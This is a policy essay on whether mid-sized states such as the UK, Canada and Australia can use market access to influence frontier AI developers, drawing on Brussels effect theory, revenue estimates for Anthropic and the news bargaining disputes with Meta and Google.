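# Market access as leverage: mid-sized states, global technology firms and frontier AI developers

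## Market access as a bargaining tool

Market access is a firm's ability to sell its product in a given country. Governments routinely grant it only to firms that meet stated requirements, an arrangement called conditional market access. For example, a carmaker has to pass the local crash test and a drug company has to run trials before selling their products. These conditions give a government some leverage over firms whose offices and laboratories are abroad, because foreign firms usually want customers in its country.

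It is an open question whether that hold is strong enough for mid-sized states to influence the companies that build advanced AI. These states have a rich or large market but no leading frontier developer of their own, and are mainly the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (DeepMind is based in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it.) Writers on AI policy often call such countries "middle powers" and include more of them in the group, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does.

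Older disputes with technology firms give mixed evidence on whether market access works as leverage. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocked news in Australia in 2021 over a law on paying publishers, and restored it after the government amended the law. Meta blocked news in Canada in 2023 over a similar law. *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) reports that the block was still in place in November 2026. Australia is the smaller market, so market size alone cannot explain the difference.

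### What a government may want to change

Some conditions concern only how a firm operates in the country, such as whether it checks children's ages or pays local publishers. Others affect the design of a product sold worldwide, such as the encryption in a messaging app. A government may also care about development conduct, which is how a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and protects it from theft before release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, discusses duties of this kind, including one requiring frontier developers to guard against model theft.

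A firm can meet a demand about local users without changing what it does elsewhere, and it can sometimes do the same with a demand about product design by building a local version. Demands about development conduct are harder to confine to one country. A developer trains a large model more or less once and then serves it everywhere, so there is no separate British training run to change. Keeping the model out of Britain also does little to reduce the risk that someone will steal it in California and misuse it anywhere.

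### Five ways a firm can respond

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks a multinational's reaction to a new rule into two decisions: whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell one compliant product everywhere or two different products. This gives three possible responses: complying worldwide, complying only for users in that country (ring-fencing) and withdrawing. A firm can also fight the rule in court or ask its home government (for most frontier developers, the US government) to get the rule changed. It can do either while complying or while threatening to leave.

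For a firm that stays, their condition for complying worldwide comes to this:

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

All the terms refer to markets outside the regulating country. R₁ is the firm's revenue there from the compliant version, and R₂ is its revenue from the non-compliant one. V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs that grow with sales of each version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate product, and D is the cost of maintaining both products. The fixed cost of meeting the new rule is left out because a firm that stays in the regulating country's market has to pay it either way.

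When the regulating country is small, R₁ and R₂ cover nearly all of the firm's business. If the compliant version is even slightly less attractive to customers elsewhere, offering it worldwide costs the firm more than a second version would. A mid-sized state should therefore expect ring-fencing unless its requirement costs little per user, pleases customers, or is very hard to confine to its own market. Firms do sometimes comply worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech everywhere. A few dominant firms can settle on the same policy more easily than many small ones, and none of them then loses ground to the others.

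To ring-fence a market, a firm must be able to tell local users from the rest. Siegmann and Anderljung expected an internet address or a national app store to be enough in most cases, at a low and mostly fixed cost. They give Tesla as a low-cost example, since it used a software update to reduce its driver-assistance features in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Even rules from a firm's home market may not change its products abroad. In August 2026 Meta settled an American trial over teenage social media addiction for up to US$18 billion and promised new protections, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. In *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement* (Karadeglija, 2026), a spokesperson said the changes were specific to the United States, so Canadian teenagers will not get them.

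A firm is likely to withdraw when compliance costs more than its local business earns, though it may remove only one feature or one type of content. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* expects something similar for AI. Where few profitable businesses use the technology, the costs of regulation and localisation could make it unprofitable for developers to offer their full range. A firm may also give up a market that is still profitable if it thinks many other governments will copy a demand.

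Going to court makes most sense for a firm when the law is unclear and delay is profitable. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes one such ambiguity in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU are meant to use their systems' output, but a firm that processes copyrighted works outside the EU could argue that European copyright law does not apply to that step. A firm with no presence in a country may be able to resist its rules even without a good legal argument. The paper also reports that lawyers in Italy and South Korea felt they had little leverage over websites hosted in the United States because of a lack of jurisdiction.

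An appeal to Washington is more promising when the US government already sees the rule as an attack on American companies and when the complaint can be included in wider talks. Meta has both advantages in Canada. *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (Shankar, 2026) reports that Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy there, called a return of news "very likely" and said that if Canada and the United States reach agreement in their trade talks, "the news stuff will be dealt with as part of that". *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) interprets the remark as a pressure tactic and notes that Canada had already dropped its digital services tax, a tax on the local revenue of large and mostly American technology companies, the year before.

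### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the best-known account of how one market's rules come to govern others. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when firms apply an EU rule worldwide although no other country has asked them to. It is de jure when other governments write the rule into their own law, sometimes because firms that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost.

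The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has influenced both how companies treat users outside the EU and what laws other countries pass. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the right to erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere. They also count Japan, Argentina and New Zealand among the countries that adopted similar laws. Mid-sized states mostly appear in this literature as recipients of EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought simple copying was most likely in jurisdictions that are smaller than the US and China, need to stay compatible with the EU and have no big AI companies at home to object. That description closely matches mid-sized states.

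*Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) gives five conditions for a state to be the source of a rule, and mid-sized states meet them unevenly.

A state's leverage over a firm depends on how much the firm sells there relative to what it sells elsewhere. EU rules on recycling cars barely affected American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers made. Bradford named the US, China and Japan, then an economy of about $5 trillion, as large enough to use market access as leverage. The list did not include Canada, South Korea or Australia, and the UK was still in the EU. An AI developer may also lose less by leaving a market than an ordinary software company would, because when computing capacity is scarce, it can use the chips that served one country to serve paying customers in another.

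Regulatory capacity means expertise, staff and the legal power to punish a firm or exclude it from the market. The UK does well on expertise, because its government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but less well on legal power. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, quotes one who complained that developers had promised the UK early access for testing and then not provided it. This is one respondent's opinion, but it shows why a skilled tester might also want a legal right to demand access to models.

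Leverage also depends on the will to write rules that are stricter than those elsewhere on at least some point. If a mid-sized state's rule matches the EU's, firms will probably comply and change very little. If it goes further, firms have to weigh the whole extra cost against access to one modest market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that companies may leave the UK rather than meet requirements they do not already meet, and considers a Brussels effect in AI more likely than a "London effect". A matching rule still has some value, since it lets the local regulator enforce the standard itself. It can also strengthen the incentive to meet the larger market's standard. New Zealand, for example, admits products with the EU's CE safety mark without further checks, so manufacturers that earn the mark can sell there too.

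Bradford's fourth condition is an inelastic target, one that cannot easily move away from the rule. Consumers are the standard example. They will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, so a small country such as Australia is as well placed on this condition as a large one. Capital and research move easily. A rule on training models in Canada therefore encourages developers to train elsewhere, but a rule on selling to Canadians does not, because it applies wherever the model was trained.

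The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that the firm cannot sensibly keep different standards in different markets. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for this. The obstacle may be legal, as in a merger, because companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It may be technical, when engineers cannot separate the service by country, or economic, when a second version is possible but would lose economies of scale. Bradford also said that only the EU met all five conditions at the time.

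### The 2022 forecast for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to AI in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, after comparing estimates based on AI spending, software sales and GDP. They concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. The de facto form seemed most likely for some of the systems the draft called "high-risk", such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The European Commission expected high-risk systems to make up only 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

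Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful idea here is "early forking". Some requirements force a developer to change a system near the start of its production, for instance by choosing different training data. Keeping two versions then requires two training runs and loses economies of scale. Other requirements can be met late in production. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, or a filter on the answers, costs little to add in one country and leave out in another. They therefore thought that developers might apply EU rules worldwide to foundation models, the large general models behind many products, if compliance required changes to training.

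Early forking can also work against a mid-sized state. In an invented example, a developer earns $20 of every $100 of its profit in the EU and $3 in Canada, and a training requirement that it cannot confine to one market would cost it $5. It would change its training for everyone to keep the EU market, but not to keep Canada's. If the change could be confined to one market, Canada might at least get a compliant Canadian version. Development conduct is about as hard to divide by market as anything a developer does, so a large market that sets conditions on it may change practice worldwide, while a small one gets nothing. If five countries of Canada's size imposed the same requirement, they would put $15 at stake, and complying would be worth the $5.

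The experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* in 2025 disagreed about whether the Brussels effect would carry the EU's AI rules around the world. The theory gives little weight to appeals to Washington. In 2014 Bradford argued that foreign governments could do little to counter the EU's rules and had only an imperfect ability to restrain the EU with sanctions. That may have been a fair assumption for a market of 500 million people, but Canada's experience since then suggests it is a poor one for a mid-sized state.

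### Credible threats and outside options

Each side's outside option in a negotiation is what it is left with if the talks fail. A threat to walk away is credible only if the party making it could accept that outcome. Under conditional market access, the government threatens to bar a firm from selling if it does not comply, and the firm threatens to leave rather than comply.

The firm's threat to withdraw is believable when compliance, including the precedent it would set, would cost the firm more than the market is worth. The firm can fall back on the rest of the world, above all its home market. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* suggests that even if large parts of the world regulated AI heavily enough to slow its spread, the American and Chinese domestic markets might be enough to sustain further progress, though investors would probably be less ambitious. Losing one mid-sized state would be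 a much smaller loss. Meta has also sustained a partial withdrawal in Canada for more than three years, which makes its next such threat easier to believe.

A government's threat to deny market access is believable when the government would rather have no service than an unregulated one, which depends on the available substitutes. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now good enough for most business work at a fraction of the American price. If so, a country that loses an American model loses convenience and some capability, but its companies can keep working. The Chinese models are weaker for tasks that need the very best models, and using them replaces reliance on the United States with some reliance on China.

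Dependence on AI can both strengthen and weaken a regulator's bargaining position. Siegmann and Anderljung expected AI to become harder to replace as businesses built it into their work. They thought this would help the regulator, because customers would keep buying and the firm would still have a reason to stay. But those customers would also suffer if the firm left. A ministry that could have accepted the loss of a chatbot in 2023 may find it much harder to threaten a firm's market access once hospitals and banks rely on its product.

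Perhaps this is why some advice to middle powers is less ambitious. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists market access, geographic position and energy as things a country could trade for investment in infrastructure if it aligns itself with one of the two AI superpowers. Developers often want to build data centres abroad anyway, so a government that asks for one is not testing how much the firm would give up to stay in its market.

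A developer also does not always control what it can offer. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. Customers in London and Tokyo lost access, although their own governments' rules had played no part in the decision.

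## Estimating what a national market is worth to an AI developer

A developer knows roughly how much it would lose by leaving a country, but the government usually has to guess because AI companies publish few figures by country. It can take the developer's worldwide revenue, subtract its home-market revenue, and divide the rest among foreign countries in proportion to a measure such as GDP or the number of users. This estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is enough to change a prediction about whether the firm would leave.

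### From worldwide revenue to a national share

The value of a national market is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company had to publish its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $80 billion a year, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

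About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short wire report from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. The report appeared almost four weeks before the public filing, so it is presumably based on a draft. Even if the figure is right, Anthropic was a much smaller company then. It took in more than seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers brought in nearly a quarter of the 2025 revenue, so the national shares for that year depend a good deal on where those two customers had their offices.

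The next step is to divide the foreign third by country. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or Russia, and the rest of the world outside the United States produced roughly $65 trillion in 2025. If each country bought Claude in proportion to its GDP, the estimates for the five mid-sized states would be as follows.

| Country | GDP in 2025 | Share of the $65 trillion | Implied share of Anthropic's revenue | Implied sales at $80 billion a year |
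| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 6.6% | 2.2% | $1.8 billion |
| UK | $4.0 trillion | 6.2% | 2.1% | $1.6 billion |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | 3.5% | 1.2% | $0.9 billion |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | 2.9% | 1.0% | $0.8 billion |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | 2.8% | 0.9% | $0.7 billion |
| All five | $14.3 trillion | 22% | 7.3% | $5.9 billion |

These figures are probably too low. Rich countries with many banks and software companies presumably spend a larger share of their GDP on AI than poorer ones, and Britain's true share could plausibly be double the one in the table. Billing creates another error, which could be in either direction, because companies often assign a sale to the customer's billing address. If a New York bank pays for its London staff, for example, the sale may count as American.

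### Usage as a proxy for revenue

National shares appear larger when measured by use. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and that use per person was higher in countries such as South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in America, Reuters reported. South Korea's population is about 15% of America's, so if "per person" means per head of population, South Koreans accounted for at least 3% of consumer use (15% of the American share of just over 20%). The same arithmetic gives Australia at least 1.6%.

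A country's share of use is a poor guide to its share of revenue, however. Foreign users accounted for nearly 80% of consumer use, but foreign customers of all kinds provided only about a third of revenue. Many consumers pay nothing, and subscriptions made up less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Most revenue comes from businesses that pay by volume. Scaling down South Korea's 3% share of use by the same ratio (a third divided by 80%) gives a little over 1%, close to the estimate from GDP. That is probably too low for a country where many people can afford subscriptions, so an estimate between 1% and 3% seems reasonable.

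The right proxy for a market's value depends on how the developer makes money. Subscriber numbers and app spending should be a better guide to OpenAI's revenue than to Anthropic's, because OpenAI has a much larger consumer business. But app spending misses subscriptions bought on the web and nearly everything businesses buy. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, which implies a rough ceiling on a small country's share of users. If all of Canada's roughly 42 million residents used ChatGPT every week, they would be only about 4% of its users, though they might be a larger share of those who pay.

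A national market's value to Google is harder to estimate, because Google builds its Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software. Someone in Seoul who pays for Google's office software is partly paying for Gemini, and no proxy can separate out that part. The South Korean government would also have to decide whether to threaten a rule that could remove only Gemini and its AI features from the country, or one that could remove all of Google, including its advertising business there.

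Officials have some sources that outside analysts lack. All five countries tax digital services that foreign companies sell to consumers, so their tax authorities should already receive returns on local subscription sales, although secrecy rules may stop them from sharing one firm's return with another ministry. A competition authority can often order a company to disclose its local sales during an investigation. For an important decision, a direct request of this kind would be more useful than refining the table.

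### When a firm stays

A firm that cares only about profit stays in a country if the margin it would lose by leaving exceeds the cost of complying plus the expected cost of other states copying the rule:

m × s × R > C + p × K

R is the firm's worldwide revenue, s is the country's share of it, and m is the fraction of each dollar of local sales that the firm would lose by leaving, net of the costs it would save. C is the yearly cost of the cheapest way to comply. K is what it would cost the firm if other states adopted the same rule, and p is how much more likely they are to adopt it if the firm complies than if it leaves. We use this difference because other states may copy the rule even if the firm leaves.

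The margin is also uncertain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which suggests a margin as high as 85%. Counting all computing, including the training of new models, costs in the third quarter were 58 cents per dollar of revenue, which lowers the margin to 42%. The higher figure is closer to the true margin here, because a firm that leaves Canada still has to train its next model. But leaving also saves local staff wages and the share of sales that cloud companies take, so 50% is a cautious round number.

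A hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of $80 billion, of which one country supplies 3%, or $2.4 billion. Leaving that country would cost the developer $1.2 billion a year. The country requires age checks and a local complaints service, which would cost $200 million a year. Complying would also make it 25 percentage points more likely that states supplying another 20% of the developer's revenue will adopt the rule. At the same cost per dollar of sales, the rule would cost $1.33 billion a year in those states, which adds an expected $333 million. Complying therefore has an expected cost of $533 million a year, less than the cost of leaving, so the developer stays.

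Now suppose the country instead requires the developer to pause training at set points so that outsiders can test the unfinished model. The developer trains one model for all its markets, and the pauses cost it $3 billion a year. An identical rule elsewhere would add no further cost, since the developer already pauses. But other states might want different tests at different points, which adds an expected cost of $400 million. The developer leaves because complying would cost $3.4 billion, nearly three times what the market is worth.

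Five such countries acting together supply 15% of the developer's revenue. Leaving them all would cost it $6 billion a year, so it now complies. It would still comply if two countries dropped out, because $3.6 billion would remain at stake, but not if a third did. A joint rule may also reduce the expected cost of other states copying it, since the states most likely to do so have already joined.

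The five real countries look less valuable than the invented ones. At the 7.3% share given in the table, they put about $2.9 billion at stake, and the developer leaves. If their true share is twice as large, they put $5.9 billion at stake, and the developer stays. An official making a demand this expensive could not tell from public figures whether the developer would stay or leave.

Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is more than the combined share for Britain and Japan in the table, so enforcing its terms perfectly could cost Anthropic more revenue than leaving both countries.

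### Scarce computing capacity

The worked example assumes the lost sales are never replaced, but a developer short of chips could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere. If it replaced a fraction r of the lost sales at the same price, leaving would cost it only (1 − r) times the original margin. At r = 75%, that cost falls from $1.2 billion to $300 million. The developer would leave rather than accept even the age checks if it could replace a little over half of the sales.

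Spare capacity increases the loss from leaving a market. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use. A developer with idle chips would therefore save little on computing by leaving, at least until its contracts ran out. In the example, the computing costs it would still owe add 15% of $2.4 billion, or $360 million, raising the loss to $1.56 billion.

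Anthropic looked short of capacity in the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to computing capacity bought at short notice. This capacity accounted for about half of the company's computing bill for the quarter and was more expensive than the rest. Anthropic's long-term commitments had reached roughly $800 billion by late October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company would need more. A firm in this position could leave a country and rent less of the expensive capacity.

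There is some evidence against a severe shortage of capacity. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that could sell all its capacity at the old prices would have had little reason to cut them, unless it feared losing customers to rivals permanently. The balance between supply and demand could also change quickly. At the end of September, Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months, while its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future sales. If demand is weaker than expected, Anthropic will find it much harder to give up a national market that brings in revenue.

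Even in a glut, the developer could use idle chips for research. Kahn puts the cost of research computing in the first half of 2026 at $9.7 billion, about four times the cost of serving customers. That figure is hard to reconcile with Sacra's, which imply about $8.9 billion for all computing in those months, but both sources indicate that research used much more computing than serving customers did. Research brings in no immediate revenue, but a developer racing to build the next model may value the extra capacity highly. A glut would therefore strengthen a government's position less than it would against an ordinary cloud company.

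### Multinational customers and future growth

A developer that withdraws from one country can also lose sales in others. Deloitte, an accounting firm with offices in all five mid-sized states, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If Claude became unavailable in Australia, Deloitte might keep it elsewhere and buy a second product for its Australian offices, or it might move the whole contract to a rival so that all its staff could use one system.

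Suppose that customers with offices in the invented country account for another 20% of the developer's revenue through their spending in other countries, and that a withdrawal would drive away one-twentieth of that spending. The developer would lose a further $800 million in sales and $400 million in margin, which raises the cost of leaving by a third. The one-twentieth is a guess, but large customers clearly matter. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Many companies already use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they can move work between them quickly. However, a developer short of chips could also resell the capacity that these customers gave up.

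Growth matters because a firm that leaves gives up future sales along with present ones. If local sales grow by 50% a year, the $1.2 billion annual margin adds up to $5.7 billion over three years, compared with $3.6 billion without growth. The firm may be able to return later, but by then customers will have built their work around a competitor's model.

Growth in a country's market helps its government most when the cost of complying with its rule is fixed. Age checks might cost a developer $200 million whether its local sales are $2 billion or $5 billion, so they become easier to bear as those sales grow. A required pause in training delays sales everywhere, so it becomes more expensive as the developer grows. With a rule of that kind, a country gains leverage only if its market grows faster than the rest of the world's.

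Rapid growth elsewhere also makes losing a national market easier to absorb. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it had lost a country that accounted for 3% of its sales at the start of the third quarter, revenue would still have risen by about 42%.

### Sales through cloud partners

About 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, according to the wire report Eastmoney carried. A Canadian company can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through an existing cloud account. Amazon and Google also supply much of Anthropic's computing power and own stakes in the company.

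Sales through cloud partners make revenue shares harder to compare. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic records the full price the customer pays and counts the partner's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue where OpenAI might report $80. A country where most customers buy through the cloud would therefore look more important to Anthropic than it is. Officials can correct for this by using the developer's margin, as long as they subtract the partner's cut.

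Partner sales also affect which firm a rule reaches. If a rule covered only direct sales, a developer with Anthropic's mix could stop selling directly and keep the 47% of its sales that go through partners. Its loss in the worked example would then fall from $1.2 billion to about $640 million, not much more than the $533 million cost of the age-check rule. The loss would be smaller still if direct customers switched to a cloud account.

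A government can close this gap by applying the rule to the model however the customer buys it. Anthropic's accounts offer some support for treating it as the responsible firm, because they record the full price of sales made through Amazon. American accounting rules generally allow this only when a company controls the service before the customer receives it, and a supplier to Amazon would book less. But a regulator's definition of a provider need not match an accountant's.

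The rule could also bind the cloud companies. They have data centres, staff and other large businesses in these countries, so they have more to lose than a developer with a small local office. But they can comply by dropping one model and selling another, and Google already offers Gemini on the same platform as Claude. A cloud company that feared a fine might remove Claude even if Anthropic wanted to stay. The official would then need to estimate what the market is worth to Amazon or Google as well as to Anthropic.

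## Making platforms pay for news in Australia and Canada

A firm that dislikes a country's rule can sometimes remove one feature and keep the rest of its business there. It then risks only the revenue that depends on that feature, so a government that judges its leverage by the value of its whole market will overestimate it. Australia and Canada both ran into this problem when they tried to make Google and Meta pay publishers for news. Australia has since passed a law that charges platforms on their local advertising whether or not they carry news.

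### Australia's 2021 bargaining code

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code became law in March 2021. The country's competition regulator had concluded that publishers could not negotiate fairly with Google and Facebook, because a newspaper needed both platforms to reach its readers but neither platform needed any one newspaper.

If a platform had a significant bargaining advantage over Australian news businesses, the Treasurer could designate it, which made it subject to the Code's bargaining rules. Any registered news business could then demand negotiations over payment, and both sides had to bargain in good faith. If they had no agreement after three months, they went to mediation and then to arbitration. A designated platform that refused to take part risked a fine of up to 10% of its Australian turnover.

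The Code used final-offer arbitration, in which each side names one sum and the arbitrators must choose one of the two rather than set a figure in between. This makes extreme offers risky. Suppose the arbitrators think a publisher's news is worth A$20 million a year to a platform. If the publisher asks for A$40 million and the platform offers A$10 million, the platform wins because its offer is closer. The publisher would have won if it had asked for A$28 million. Since neither side knows what the arbitrators think, both have a reason to make moderate offers, and often a reason to settle before the hearing.

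Facebook blocked news on 18 February 2021, while the bill was still before the Senate. Australians could no longer see or share news on the platform, and nobody elsewhere could share Australian news. The block also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook restored news by the end of the month.

The most important amendment required the Treasurer, before designating a platform, to consider whether it had already contributed to Australian journalism through commercial deals. The Treasurer also had to give a month's notice, and the parties had to try mediation before arbitration. Another amendment clarified that a platform could pay publishers different amounts without breaking the Code's rule against discriminating between them. Together these changes offered Facebook a way to avoid designation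 by signing enough deals of its own choosing.

Google and Facebook both took this route, and no Treasurer ever designated either company. In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, opposition senator Henderson put the result at more than 30 agreements, reportedly worth around A$250 million a year. Google signed about 70% of the agreements. The contracts are confidential, so the total value is an estimate. The platforms also chose whom to pay. Facebook refused to deal with SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Neither could take Facebook to arbitration because the Treasurer had not designated it.

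Most of Facebook's contracts ran for three years. In March 2024 Meta announced it would not renew them and would close Facebook News, a separate tab for news stories, in Australia the following month. Meta said use of the tab had already fallen by more than 80%, according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026).

The government could have responded by designating Meta, but the Code required a designated platform to bargain only if it made news available, so Meta could have avoided the duty by blocking news again. In *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (Albanese, Wells and Mulino, 2026), the government later described this as a limitation of the Code. Henderson told the Senate that Meta had broken the law, but that seems inconsistent with the Code, which imposed no duty to bargain on a platform that the Treasurer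 had not designated.

Rod Sims, who ran the competition regulator when it designed the Code, favoured a simpler fix. As Henderson describes it, the Code would have treated a platform as publishing news whether or not it did. Meta would then have faced arbitration even after blocking news, though the arbitrators would have had the odd task of pricing news that the platform did not carry.

### Canada's Online News Act

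Canada passed the Online News Act in June 2023. The Act kept the Australian sequence of negotiation, mediation and final-offer arbitration but dropped the Treasurer's discretion over which platforms to designate. It applied automatically to any search engine or social media service above set size thresholds, which only Google and Meta met. A platform could avoid arbitration if the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, accepted that its voluntary deals were good enough. Links counted as making news available, so a platform could owe money even if it showed only a headline linking to the publisher's own site.

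Meta tested a block on news that June and extended it to all Canadian users from August. Google announced that it would remove Canadian news from its search results when the Act took effect in December. Officials had estimated that the draft regulations would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million. Meta's Canadian business was worth far more than C$62 million a year, so the company would almost certainly have paid if the only alternative had been leaving Canada.

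Google settled in November 2023, agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. This was about 58% of the official estimate. The final regulations let Google pay a single collective that divides the money among publishers, so it did not have to negotiate with hundreds of them. In 2024 the CRTC exempted Google from arbitration for five years. Google therefore got a lower bill and, perhaps more importantly, a fixed one. It has preferred lump sums elsewhere too. PIJI, an Australian research group on public interest journalism, reports that Taiwan's planned bargaining law stalled after Google committed NT$300 million.

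### Why Google stayed and Meta left

News is more useful to a search engine than to a social network. People search for a bushfire, an election result or a company's name and expect to find articles about it. A search engine without news articles would be obviously worse, and users could switch to a rival within seconds. In January 2021 Google threatened to close its search engine in Australia, and Microsoft promptly offered Bing as a replacement. Google then signed deals with news publishers instead of leaving.

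Facebook can replace a news story with a friend's photograph or a video, and the user may hardly notice. Meta said in 2024 that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. According to AdNews, Meta also says that daily and monthly use of Facebook in Canada rose after the block. Meta has an interest in making that claim, but it has kept the block for more than three years, which suggests that any loss has been small.

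Meta offers a different explanation, based more on fairness than on commercial need. Curran, its policy head in Canada, told a parliamentary committee that Google collects news from publishers' sites, whereas publishers post on Facebook voluntarily to reach more readers (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*). The distinction is real, but it does not explain why Meta paid for news in Australia, where publishers posted on Facebook in the same way.

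The design of the two laws probably explains more. The amended Australian Code let Meta decide whom to pay and how much, as long as the Treasurer was satisfied with the overall result. The Canadian Act used fixed thresholds instead of a minister's judgment, so Meta could not avoid the Act by signing a few deals with large publishers. Timing also mattered, because by 2023 Meta had lost interest in news as a product, and paying in Canada would have encouraged several other governments that were considering laws like Australia's.

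### Ottawa's position in 2026

In January 2026 the heritage minister's office told Osman and Patriquin that the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing the Act or its regulations. But two unnamed sources told them that officials were discussing possible changes with Meta. Later that month the minister, Marc Miller, confirmed that talks were under way but called them "very preliminary" (paNOW, *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news to Facebook*, 2026). By then, Washington had listed the Act as an irritant in trade negotiations.

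Canadians briefly saw some news on Facebook and Instagram that month, though links to individual stories remained blocked. Meta said it was not running a test and suggested the cause might be a bug. The block was still in place in November, when Curran was linking its removal to the trade talks.

A bargain with Meta could endanger the C$100 million that Google pays Canadian publishers. Google pays because the Act would otherwise force it into arbitration, and the president of the newspaper company Torstar told Osman and Patriquin that the money would probably disappear if the government changed the law significantly. Ottawa might avoid this by exempting social media and keeping search engines under the Act, an approach that roughly follows from Curran's distinction between Google and Meta. Publishers would then keep Google's money and regain their Facebook readers. But Meta would have paid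 nothing, and other firms would learn that blocking news for long enough can win an exemption.

### The News Bargaining Incentive

Australia designed the News Bargaining Incentive so that platforms could not avoid paying by removing news. The government announced it in December 2024, and parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. The law charges large platforms a percentage of their local advertising revenue and reduces the charge if they pay Australian publishers. According to the Australian Taxation Office, it took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

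A company is liable if it earns more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia and runs either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users there or a search service with more than 10 million. Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn are the companies expected to qualify.

The rate in the final law is 2.75%, the figure given in two professional firms' summaries, KPMG's *Australia* (2026) and JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms to pay* (2026) and several other reports from the day the law passed give 2.5%, the rate before a late amendment. Henderson explains the change. Treasury expected the 2.5% rate to produce A$200–250 million a year for publishers, and the opposition objected that this was no more than the 2021 deals had paid.

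The charge was initially 2.25% of a platform's total Australian revenue. In August, the government narrowed the base to advertising revenue and raised the rate to compensate. It also tightened the conditions for a discount, raising the minimum number of deals from four to six and finally to eight (CCIA, *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns*, 2026).

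Each dollar a platform pays to a large news company takes A$1.50 off the platform's charge. Each dollar it pays to a small or medium one (broadly, one with turnover below A$50 million) takes off A$2. No single news company can account for more than 25% of the charge, and a platform with fewer than eight deals gets no reduction. A platform can carry unused credit forward to later years but cannot claim it as a refund.

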